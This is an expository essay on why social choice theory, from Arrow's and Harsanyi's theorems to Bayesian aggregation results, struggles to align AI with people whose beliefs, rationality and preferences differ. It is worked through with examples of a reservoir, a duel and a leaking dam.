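# Limits of social choice theory for aligning AI with people who differ in beliefs, rationality and changing preferences

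## What social choice theory assumes about the people it counts

Social choice theory studies procedures that turn the votes, preferences or judgments of many people into one collective result. It goes back to eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda favoured different ways of counting votes. Its modern form dates from around 1950, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked which properties any voting method could combine, instead of examining methods one at a time. Economists have since used the theory to compare policies, and political scientists to compare electoral systems. AI researchers have recently taken it up because a single AI system serves many people who disagree about what it should do, and its developers must still choose how it behaves.

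Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, split the task of aligning AI with human values into a technical part (how to build a set of values into a machine) and a normative part (which set to build in). Gabriel argued that learning values from people's behaviour does not avoid the normative part, because someone must still decide whose behaviour goes into the data and whether to include people who are plainly unethical. In a population with many moral outlooks, Gabriel thought the sensible aim was to find a fair way of deciding, without first settling which morality is true.

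Developers already combine people's judgments, often without choosing how. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. When those people disagree, the training has to reconcile their judgments somehow. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) regarded the result as an implicit, opaque and possibly flawed form of voting, and wanted developers to choose a method openly.

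A social choice rule is a procedure that turns the preferences of many people into one collective ranking or decision. Majority voting is such a rule, and formally so is dictatorship. There are far more possible rules than anyone needs, as a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows. Three people who vote yes or no on one proposal can produce eight different sets of votes. A rule assigns a yes, a no or a tie to each set, so there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules.

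Most of these are absurd, but the choice among the sensible ones still matters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count awards two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the alternatives two at a time. Here the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so the method drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B wins. The three methods therefore choose three different winners from the same rankings.

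### Beliefs and values

A person's preference for one action over another depends on both her beliefs and her values. This further complication is often hard to see in elections, but it matters a good deal for a machine that acts. Her beliefs are about which outcomes will follow from each action, and with what probabilities, while her values are about which outcomes are better. Decision theorists express the value of an outcome for a person as a number, its utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. A person who maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest total.

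In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory, the probabilities are the person's own. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler extend his model from one person to a society. Each individual has preferences over acts, represented by a utility function and a probability distribution, and so does society.

Suppose an AI system runs the gates of a reservoir above a valley. It can release water now or hold it back, and the coming month may bring heavy rain or stay dry. Ines farms in the valley and needs the water if the month is dry. Jonas lives beside the river and fears a flood. Their utilities, invented for the purpose on a scale from 0 to 10, are these:

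| | Heavy rain | Dry month |
|---|---|---|
| Release the water | Ines 8, Jonas 10 | Ines 0, Jonas 6 |
| Hold the water | Ines 6, Jonas 0 | Ines 10, Jonas 8 |

Suppose Ines puts the chance of heavy rain at 10 per cent. A release is then worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8 to her, and holding is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. Jonas puts the chance at 90 per cent, so a release is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 to him, and holding is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4. If the system asks them what it should do, Ines will say hold and Jonas will say release.

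Ines and Jonas may disagree because their forecasts differ, not because the interests of the farm and the house conflict. If they shared a forecast of 90 per cent, Ines would also favour a release (7.2 against 6.4), and if they shared a forecast of 10 per cent, Jonas would also favour holding (again 7.2 against 6.4). Their values would lead them to different choices only if the probability they shared were between one in six and five in six. Their votes on the two actions don't show whether the disagreement comes from values or forecasts, so a system that has only the votes cannot tell whether to look for a compromise or a better forecast.

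### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) avoids the complication by having people rank social states. A social state is a complete description of a society, including who has which goods, how much work each person does, and which collective activities take place, even the erection of statues to famous men. Someone who ranks complete descriptions needs no beliefs about consequences, because the descriptions already include them. However, in the paper's opening example, a community chooses between disarmament, cold war and hot war. These are courses of action, and people who argue about disarmament argue largely about what it would lead to.

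The theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, it places five conditions on such a rule:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
2. Its output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties but never a circle (social ordering).
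3. If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking agrees (the Pareto principle, in its weak form).
4. Nobody's strict preferences prevail in every case regardless of what the others want (non-dictatorship).
5. The collective ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that once there are more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five.

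Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition. Suppose one person ranks three alternatives A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it fails the fifth condition, as Arrow showed with an election among four candidates. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w and one ranks them z, w, x, y. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, x wins with 10 points and z is second with 8. If y is removed and first place is now worth three points, x and z tie with 7 points each, so x loses its outright win even though every voter ranked y below x.

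Arrow's 1950 proof that every other rule also fails, given for two people and three alternatives, depends on how power over one pair of alternatives spreads to the others. Suppose the rule ranks x above y whenever person 1 prefers x to y and person 2 prefers y to x. If person 1 ranks the alternatives x, y, z and person 2 ranks them y, z, x, the collective ranking has x above y by supposition, and y above z because both people do. It must therefore have x above z, although only person 1 prefers x to z. By independence, the position of y cannot affect this result, so person 1 gets her way whenever she prefers x to z and person 2 prefers z to x. The same argument, repeated, shows that she gets her way on every pair. A rule that instead declares a tie on all contested pairs also leads to a contradiction.

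Arrow presented his conditions as value judgments that readers could reject, and many have rejected at least one. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual way to avoid his impossibility theorem is to weaken independence, so that preferences about other alternatives may affect how society ranks a pair. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) instead attributes the problem to a premise that Arrow left implicit, that society should use the same ranking to choose from every menu of options. The Pareto principle has been less controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arrow's remark that it is "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". This is hard to dispute when people rank complete social states, but the principle is a much stronger claim when they rank actions and disagree about what those actions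 will lead to.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In Arrow's framework, people submit only rankings. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he saw no use for information about how strong people's preferences are. The economist John Harsanyi started from the same scepticism. In his 1955 article, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he granted that critics had demolished the naive idea of social welfare as a sum of individual utilities, but he then derived a sum by a different argument.

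The change lies in what people rank. Harsanyi's people compare lotteries, in which each outcome comes with a probability. As Pivato and Tchouante (2024) state the result, if every individual maximises expected utility, if society does so too, and if society's preferences between lotteries respect the Pareto principle, then society's utility must be a weighted average of the individuals' utilities. For two people, and up to a constant that affects no comparison,

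W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂,

where W is society's utility for an outcome, u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities for it, and w₁ and w₂ are weights.

Any lottery gives Ines one expected utility and Jonas another, so we can represent it as a pair of numbers. If two lotteries have the same pair, both people are indifferent between them, and by the version of the Pareto principle that covers indifference, so is society. Society's valuation therefore depends only on the pair. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, Ines values the toss exactly halfway between her values for the two. The same is true of Jonas, and of society, since it also maximises expected utility. A biased coin shifts all three valuations in the same proportion. Society's valuation must therefore be a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, because no other kind of function preserves these proportions for every mixture.

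Suppose the weights are equal and everyone accepts a forecast that gives heavy rain a 60 per cent chance. We can calculate each person's expected utility and then add the results. A release gives Ines 4.8 and Jonas 8.4, for a total of 13.2, while holding gives them 7.6 and 3.2, for a total of 10.8. We can also add their utilities for each outcome first and then calculate the expected total. For a release, the sum is 8 + 10 = 18 if heavy rain follows and 0 + 6 = 6 if the month is dry, so the expected total is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 6 = 13.2. For holding, the sums are 6 and 18, so the expected total is 10.8. Both methods favour a release, so the system should open the gates.

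The two routes agree because 0.6 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 equals 0.6 × (8 + 10). This step relies on everyone using the same probabilities. Since Ines's utility and Jonas's are both multiplied by 0.6, that number can be factored out and used as society's own probability.

If Ines and Jonas instead use their private forecasts, a 10 per cent chance of rain for Ines and 90 per cent for Jonas, their expected utilities from a release add up to 0.8 + 9.6 = 10.4, and those from holding also add up to 10.4. With society's utilities still at 18 and 6, a release is worth 10.4 only if the chance of rain is about 37 per cent, and holding is worth 10.4 only if it is about 63 per cent. No single forecast produces both totals. Economists later proved an impossibility theorem for people who differ in beliefs as well as values, so the mismatch is not peculiar to these numbers.

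Harsanyi did not overlook this; he was working on a different problem. Mongin and Pivato (2018) classify his work as being about risk, where the probabilities are given as part of the problem, as in roulette. They reserve the word "uncertainty" for problems like Savage's, in which each person supplies her own probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante consider the reliance on known, objective probabilities a real limit on how widely the theorem applies. Few decisions worth handing to an AI system come with such probabilities.

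### Two old difficulties and three assumptions

Most of the commentary on Arrow and Harsanyi concerns voting cycles and the difficulty of comparing one person's utility with another's. Both problems would remain even if people were fully informed and had stable preferences. The three voters in Condorcet's cycle may agree on every fact, and each has a consistent ranking that never has to change. The cycle arises because they want different things.

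Comparing utilities causes trouble in the reservoir case even with the shared forecast of 60 per cent. Doubling all of Ines's numbers does not change her preferences, because utility, like temperature, has no natural unit. But it changes the decision from release to holding, since the total for a release is now 9.6 + 8.4 = 18.0 and the total for holding is 15.2 + 3.2 = 18.4. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that there are weights but does not determine what they are. The forum essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that the original result allows some people to count for more than others. According to the essay, an assumption of equality is easy to add, but Harsanyi did not think he needed one. He held that anyone who judges rationally and impersonally will arrive at the plain average of everyone's utilities, with no further ethical premise.

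Social choice theory has remedies for these older problems, but they require comparisons between people. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to allow such comparisons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that any of several kinds is enough: how well off two people are, how much each gains from a change, or whether each is above some common zero. Each kind makes possible rules that satisfy the counterparts of all Arrow's conditions. Adding up utilities is one such rule. But even a perfect measure of everyone's utility would show only how much a flood matters to Jonas and a failed crop to Ines, and not how likely rain is or what to do when they disagree about that.

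Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems both assume that everyone shares the same world model, an account of which outcomes follow from which actions and with what probability. Arrow's social states already include the consequences of actions, while Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. An AI system that asks people to judge actions, policies or answers can't rely on either assumption, because each person judges with their own world model.

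Both theorems also need people to choose consistently. Arrow's two axioms are that a person can compare any two alternatives and that, if she finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, she finds x at least as good as z. Together they give her a ranking, so her choices between pairs determine what she would choose from any larger set. Harsanyi also required people to be consistent about lotteries. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls it unsurprising that individuals often violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that whether someone picks A over B can depend on whether C is available.

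The evidence an AI system receives is even messier because it is usually behaviour. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning preferences, describes a smart pantry that sees its owner eat Doritos whenever they are available and concludes that she prefers them. She might rather eat something healthier but give in when the bag is there. The chapter also cites studies in which doctors' prescribing shifts over the day as they tire. A rule that treats morning and afternoon prescriptions as equally good evidence of medical judgment mistakes the effects of fatigue for the doctors' values. Gabriel asked what an AI agent should do for a person who lacks important information or reasons badly. Arrow's theorem doesn't address that question because it assumes that no one lacks important information or reasons badly.

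Finally, social choice theory assumes that preferences stay fixed. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise attributes to Arrow without giving a book or page, he assumes that individual values "are taken as data" and that the decision process itself cannot change them. This assumption is broad, because by a person's values Arrow meant her whole ranking of social states, including her standards of fairness. In the same passage he notes that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had called the assumption unreal. He kept it because, if the method of choosing can change what people value, it becomes much harder to say what it means for one method to be better than another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes the same starting point as normal for the whole field, which takes preferences as given and studies only how to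 combine them.

Unrestricted domain requires a rule to produce an answer for every combination of preferences, so the rule will still produce one after people's preferences change. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow wanted the condition because whoever designs a rule does not yet know what people prefer. The combinations represent what people might turn out to want, not how their preferences change over time. Suppose the system holds the water back for three wet years, and Jonas, who has moved his furniture upstairs and grown fond of the lake at his door, now prefers it that way. The rule gives one result for his preferences three years ago and possibly another for his preferences today. Both results satisfy whatever conditions the rule satisfies, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them, even though the system's own decision changed what Jonas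 prefers.

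## Two people who agree to a duel: unanimity built on opposite beliefs

People with different world models sometimes agree about what to do, and the Pareto principle then requires society to agree with them. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, doubted that it should. They imagined two gentlemen who have arranged a duel that only one will survive, although either can still withdraw. Each man's utility is 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he loses. Each believes he has at least an 85 per cent chance of winning.

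If each man thinks he has exactly an 85 per cent chance of winning, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 to him, more than the 0 he would get by withdrawing, so both want to fight. They could not both want this if they agreed on each man's chance of winning. Suppose both give the first man a probability p of winning. The duel is then worth p − 5(1 − p) to him, which is above zero only if p exceeds 5/6, or about 83 per cent. It is worth (1 − p) − 5p to the second man, which is above zero only if p is below 1/6. Between these two values neither man would want to fight, and outside them only one would.

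The two men's utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins. A society that counts the men equally therefore regards the duel as a loss, yet the Pareto principle requires it to prefer the duel. A society could expect a gain from the duel, under any forecast of who wins, only if it counted one man more than five times as much as the other.

Gilboa and colleagues claimed only that the two men's consent does not justify the duel, because their agreement results from opposite tastes and opposite beliefs cancelling out. They did not conclude that society should stop the duel.

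Society might instead form its own opinion by averaging people's probabilities and utilities separately. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1968 that this can overturn a unanimous choice. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, adapts his example to two people, Alice and Bob, who must choose between options x and y:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
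| Option x | Alice 10, Bob 2 | Alice 3, Bob 9 |
| Option y | Alice 1, Bob 9 | Alice 6, Bob 2 |

Alice gives state 1 a probability of 20 per cent, so x is worth 4.4 to her and y is worth 5.0. Bob gives it 70 per cent, so x is worth 4.1 to him and y is worth 6.9. Both prefer y. But if we average their probabilities, which gives state 1 a probability of 45 per cent, and also average their utilities, x is worth 6 and y is worth 4.45. Raiffa thought society should use the averages and therefore choose x.

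### Why no other average works

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) shows that the problem extends beyond this way of averaging. It considers every procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. It also requires the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. Only dictatorial procedures for beliefs, in which the group always adopts the same member's beliefs, satisfy these conditions.

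Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without considering procedures. He took one group of people with given beliefs and values, and asked what preferences society could have if it maximises expected utility, as its members do, and respects the Pareto principle. If people's beliefs and values are diverse enough, society has to copy a single person's preferences.

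Mongin's proof in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* takes only a few lines of algebra. For two people, let p₁(s) be the probability that person 1 gives to state s, and u₁(x) her utility for outcome x. Person 2 has p₂ and u₂, and society has p₀ and u₀. We choose the utility scales so that some reference outcome, such as "no duel", is worth zero to both people and to society.

1. Society's value for any act is a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, with weights w₁ and w₂. This follows from the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem, applied to acts.
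2. Consider an act that leads to x in state s and to the reference outcome in every other state. Only state s contributes to its value, so p₀(s)u₀(x) = w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + w₂p₂(s)u₂(x).
3. Consider an act that leads to x in every state. Each person's probabilities add up to one, so u₀(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x).
4. Multiply the equation in step 3 by p₀(s) and subtract the equation in step 2. The result is w₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + w₂[p₀(s) − p₂(s)]u₂(x) = 0.

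The last equation must hold for every outcome x. Suppose the two utilities are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. The two terms then cannot cancel for every x, so both must be zero. Anyone with a non-zero weight must therefore hold society's beliefs. If the two people's beliefs differ, only one of them can have a non-zero weight, and that person's beliefs and values become society's.

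If society counts both men equally, its utility for the first man's victory is 1 + (−5) = −4. By the equation in step 2, the probability society gives to that victory, multiplied by −4, must equal 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10. Society would therefore have to give the first man a −2.5 per cent probability of winning.

A stronger Pareto principle also requires society to prefer an option if one person prefers it and everyone else is indifferent. Everyone must then have a positive weight, which rules out even dictatorship. If two people have different beliefs and linearly independent utilities, no consistent preferences for society can satisfy this principle.

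With more than two people, the result needs stronger conditions. If all their utilities are linearly independent, everyone with a non-zero weight must still share society's beliefs. Society could then represent a group with the same beliefs, but it would have to ignore everyone else. But linear independence fails when many people evaluate few outcomes. With three outcomes, as in the duel, at most two people can have linearly independent utilities. Mongin found that compromises may then be possible, but only with weights that happen to make the terms of the equation cancel, and such weights need not be fair.

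Mongin also tried to escape the contradiction by dropping the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. This assumption is often false, since money is worth less to a person in states where she is dead. If utilities can vary freely between states, society can add up everyone's expected utilities without contradiction, but preferences no longer reveal beliefs. A probability of 1/2 with a utility of 4 contributes as much to an expected utility as a probability of 1/4 with a utility of 8, so nobody can tell from a person's preferences which pair she holds. When Mongin added enough structure to identify the probabilities again, forms of dictatorship returned for particular sets of states.

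### Agreement without shared reasons

The theorem shows that the Pareto principle conflicts with a consistent society, but not which of the two to give up. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, argued directly against the principle. He assumed that everyone is rational and can give reasons for their preferences. An observer who ranks options on society's behalf also needs reasons. The fact that people prefer an option is not itself a reason, so the observer must rely on people's reasons for preferring it. If those reasons conflict, the Pareto principle gives no basis for choosing among them. Mongin called agreement based on conflicting reasons spurious unanimity. The observer need not follow such agreement, but is not committed to the opposite choice either.

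Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country agree. One group there expects it to bring in so many goods and people that the traditional way of life disappears, which they would welcome because they consider it backward. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Both groups therefore want the bridge, but for Mongin their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

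Suppose Ines puts the chance of frost in May at 40 per cent and Jonas puts it at 30. They also disagree about a piece of common land, which Ines wants for an orchard and Jonas for a landing stage. Under plan A, the village plants the orchard if there is frost or if two coins both land heads, and otherwise builds the landing stage. Plan B swaps the two outcomes. Ines gives plan A a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55 per cent chance of producing an orchard. Jonas puts that chance at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 47.5 per cent, which leaves 52.5 per cent for the landing stage. Both therefore prefer plan A, though they want opposite things from it. Mongin showed that in Savage's theory any two people whose probabilities differ, and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, will agree spuriously on infinitely many pairs of acts.

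Mongin also applied the argument to a second version of the bridge story, in which everyone knows that the old way of life will disappear and that the poor will gain some convenience. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes. Mongin would disregard their agreement here too, which is harder to accept, because nobody has made a mistake and each group gets a result it prefers on balance. A baker and a customer also trade for opposite reasons, since each would rather have what the other gives up. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) instead distinguishes between tastes and beliefs. People commonly accept trade that arises from different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but trade that arises from incompatible beliefs may mean that someone is mistaken. That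 seems the better objection to the duel, since the problem is that the men's forecasts cannot both be accurate, not that they hope for different outcomes.

### Respect for people's own judgement of risk

The duellists might answer that society should respect their judgement of the risk as well as their values. Metschl notes that people may insist on a unanimous choice even when they know they reached it from radically different beliefs and values, and that it is unclear how far a planner may then overrule them. The duellists are in this position if each knows the other expects to win.

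In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin replied that the case for the Pareto principle depends on people's authority over values, and that nobody has the same authority over facts. Evidence and logic can show that a factual judgement is wrong. For example, a duellist may decide for himself how bad it would be to die, but he can be wrong about how well he shoots.

Each duellist may treat the other's confidence as evidence about who will win. Harsanyi held that rational people differ in their beliefs only because they have different information. The game theorist Robert Aumann later proved a related result about two people with a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any evidence. If their current probabilities are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. Duellists with a common prior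 could not both remain 85 per cent sure of winning once their confidence was common knowledge. But people may not have a common prior, and as Metschl observes, many decisions have to be made before all disagreement is gone.

The duellists' answer is stronger as an argument for leaving them alone. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that what citizens unanimously decide should happen. People can decide on something without preferring it, as when they vote tactically for a candidate. So society could permit the duel because the decision belongs to the two men, and still rank it below not duelling.

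An AI system that has to carry out the choice itself does not have that option. Suppose Ines now gives heavy rain a 90 per cent chance and Jonas gives it only 20 per cent. Ines wants a release because she expects rain. Jonas does not expect it, but he fears a flood so much that he wants a release anyway (6.8 for a release, 6.4 for holding the water). The system receives two votes for opening the gates. If Jonas's forecast is accurate, a release is worth only 1.6 to Ines and holding the water is worth 9.2, so the total for both people is 8.4 for a release and 15.6 for holding. In that case, Ines would probably lose the crop she was trying to protect if the system followed the unanimous vote.

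### Judging by expectations or by results

There are two ways to evaluate such a choice. The first, ex ante judgement, calculates each person's expected utility using their own probabilities and then combines the results. With equal weights, the duel scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, so society approves it. This method respects every unanimous preference, but here it leads society to approve a duel that it knows will end with a total utility of −4.

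Ex post judgement uses only people's utilities for outcomes, not their beliefs. Society combines these into a social utility for each outcome, then weights the social utilities by its own probabilities. The duel scores −4 whatever those probabilities are, so society rejects it. Despite the method's name, society applies it before anyone knows the result. The economist Peter Hammond is one of its leading defenders. Mongin gives it qualified support in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* because he considers its foundations firmer than those of the ex ante method.

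He also set out its weaknesses. People's judgments of outcomes contain forecasts too, so separating acts from outcomes does not fully separate facts from values. A large fortune is worth much less to someone who knows that he will die tomorrow. Similarly, a duellist who values victory at 1 may be assuming that no court will punish him for it. The ex post method would accept that figure, although it may contain the kind of error that the method is meant to exclude.

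The ex post method also needs more information than the ex ante method, which requires little knowledge of why people prefer what they do. The ex post method requires knowing people's values separately from their beliefs, and votes alone are not enough to separate the two.

Society also needs its own forecast, and Mongin complained that the ex post school does not explain where to get one. Pivato and Tchouante think it reasonable to treat that question separately, because what society should believe is a problem about knowledge, while how it should weigh people's interests is a problem of ethics. The forecast makes no difference to the duel, where the total is −4 whoever wins, but it decides what to do at the reservoir. With equal weights, releasing water has the higher expected total if heavy rain is more likely than not, and holding it does if heavy rain is less likely.

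## Weaker unanimity rules for people whose beliefs differ

The duel discredits only some unanimous choices, and several economists have tried to restrict the Pareto principle to those that deserve respect. Gilboa and colleagues proposed the best-known restriction in the article that introduced the duel. They call an act a lottery if everyone gives the same probability to each of its outcomes, even if they disagree about other things. Their restricted Pareto condition applies only to lotteries. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too.

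Everyone agrees on the odds of a lottery, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to lotteries unchanged, and society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The condition also limits what society can believe. Suppose Ines and Jonas both give some event a 50 per cent chance. One act leads to an orchard if the event happens and to a landing stage if it doesn't, and a second act swaps the two outcomes. Ines and Jonas are both indifferent between these acts, so society must be too. Unless society values the orchard and the landing stage equally, it must therefore also give the event a 50 per cent chance.

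The result for 50 per cent also constrains society's other probabilities. Suppose Ines gives events A and B a 30 per cent chance each and Jonas gives them 60 per cent each, but society gives A 50 per cent and B 40. Gilboa and colleagues assume that any event can be divided as finely as one likes, so there is a third event whose probability, for each person and for society, is halfway between that of A and that of B not happening. For Ines this is (30 + 70)/2 = 50 per cent, and for Jonas (60 + 40)/2 = 50 per cent, but for society it is (50 + 60)/2 = 55 per cent. The previous step rules this out. Society's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the individuals' probabilities for it. A similar argument shows that it must be a weighted sum of them, with weights that add up to one.

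The weights on forecasts need not match the weights on utilities, so society could count Ines's and Jonas's interests equally and still rely mostly on Jonas's forecast. But the condition does not guarantee positive weights, and it even allows one person to receive all the weight, so Gilboa and colleagues would add further conditions to rule this out. Because the two men disagree about who will win the duel, it is not a lottery, and society is free to reject it.

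### Agreement that rests on different information

People can also agree on a probability for bad reasons. Suppose the dam above the valley is leaking. Everyone knows that of its last 70 leaks, 30 were in the east wall, 30 in the west wall and 10 at the gate. The village can send masons, who can repair either wall, or a mechanic, who can repair only the gate. Ines has inspected the west wall and found it sound. That leaves 30 past leaks in the east wall against 10 at the gate, so she thinks the masons have a 75 per cent chance of success. Jonas has inspected the east wall, found it sound, and reached the same 75 per cent. Neither knows about the other's inspection.

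Ines and Jonas want the same thing and assign the same probability to the masons succeeding. The version of the restricted condition that covers preference as well as indifference therefore requires society to send the masons. But the two inspections together rule out both walls, so the leak must be at the gate.

Mongin and Pivato (2019) call this complementary ignorance in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. In an example from Pivato and Tchouante, two individuals and a planner first assign an event probabilities of 1/8, 1/10 and 1/6. Each then learns something different, and all three revise their probability to 1/4. Any two of them could have deduced that the event had happened by pooling their information. The restricted condition did not apply to the event until the three received this information, and then it led society to the wrong choice.

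Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to avoid the mistake. Ines's probabilities are 0 for the west wall, 75 per cent for the east wall and 25 per cent for the gate. If society takes a plain average of her forecast and Jonas's, it gives each wall 37.5 per cent and the gate 25. This hides that Ines has ruled out the west wall and Jonas the east wall.

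### Arithmetic and geometric averages

To take a geometric average of two forecasts, society multiplies the two probabilities of each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. For the leak, Ines gives the west wall a probability of zero and Jonas gives the east wall a probability of zero, so both walls end up at zero and the gate gets 100 per cent.

The two kinds of average also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose Ines gives heavy rain a 10 per cent chance and Jonas gives it 60 per cent. Both then see a barometer reading that is twice as likely before heavy rain as before a dry month. By Bayes' rule, each of them doubles the odds of heavy rain. Society can average the forecasts after Ines and Jonas have updated them, or average first and then update the result:

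| Chance of heavy rain | Before the reading | After the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10% | 18% |
| Jonas | 60% | 75% |
| Arithmetic: update, then average | – | 47% |
| Arithmetic: average, then update | 35% | 52% |
| Geometric: update, then average | – | 45% |
| Geometric: average, then update | 29% | 45% |

With equal weights, the better choice at the reservoir changes at 50 per cent, so a society that uses arithmetic averages would hold the water or release it depending on when it did the averaging, although the forecasts and the evidence are the same. With geometric averages the order makes no difference. If Ines's odds are o₁, Jonas's are o₂ and her forecast has weight w, then the group's odds are

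o₁ʷ × o₂¹⁻ʷ.

Doubling both people's odds multiplies this by 2ʷ × 2¹⁻ʷ = 2, which is exactly what happens when the group doubles its own odds.

Dietrich (2021) proved in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group can both maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule only if it combines its members' utilities arithmetically and their beliefs geometrically, assuming the aggregation rule is continuous and meets a minimal Pareto requirement. A group using the rule that Gilboa and colleagues derived can maximise expected utility but cannot update consistently.

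Geometric averaging works for evidence that everyone has seen. It identified the leak correctly here only because both inspections were conclusive. Suppose instead that an inspection misses one leak in ten. For the west wall, the east wall and the gate, Ines's probabilities are then in the ratio 3 : 30 : 10 and Jonas's 30 : 3 : 10, so each gives the gate 23 per cent. Together, the two inspections imply a ratio of 3 : 3 : 10, which gives the gate 62.5 per cent. But the geometric average gives it only about 35 per cent, so society would still send the masons. To get the right answer, society has to multiply the two forecasts and divide by the probabilities both people held before the inspections, so it needs to know those earlier probabilities as well as the present forecasts.

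### A belief that everyone could hold

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues require that everyone prefer an option and that some single belief, if everyone held it, would justify each person's preference. People don't have to agree on any probabilities. The duel fails this condition because no forecast of the winner would make both men want to fight.

The condition is less reliable in the reservoir example. Ines puts the chance of heavy rain at 90 per cent and Jonas puts it at 20, yet the condition accepts their unanimous vote for a release because any shared forecast above 5/6 would lead both to choose it. The condition requires only that some shared belief could justify everyone's preference, even if Jonas may consider that belief far too high.

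*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Billot and Qu, 2021) proposes a related restriction, a "belief-proof" Pareto condition under which unanimity counts only for beliefs that society can consider reasonable. This is equivalent to taking weighted averages of utilities and beliefs separately. Someone has to decide which beliefs are reasonable. And if beliefs are combined by arithmetic average, masons are still sent to the leak at the gate.

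### Separate rules for interests and forecasts

The restricted condition settles together whose interests count and what society should believe, two questions that Pivato and Tchouante want to keep separate. Mongin and Pivato had already separated them by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. For example, everyone might agree about the odds of a coin toss but disagree about the weather. In one of their two solutions, society must follow unanimous preferences only between prospects that depend on the coin, with the weather held fixed. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine society's beliefs about the weather. This avoids both complementary ignorance and spurious unanimity.

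Their other solution keeps the full Pareto principle, and society forms no weather forecast. Once the weather is known, each person's utility counts in proportion to the probability they gave that weather. If Ines gave heavy rain a 10 per cent chance and Jonas 90, then after heavy rain Jonas's utility would count nine times as much as hers. Mongin and Pivato note that one could defend this as a reward for good prediction, but that luck in forecasting seems a poor basis for social ethics. This solution avoids complementary ignorance, but society would still approve the duel under it.

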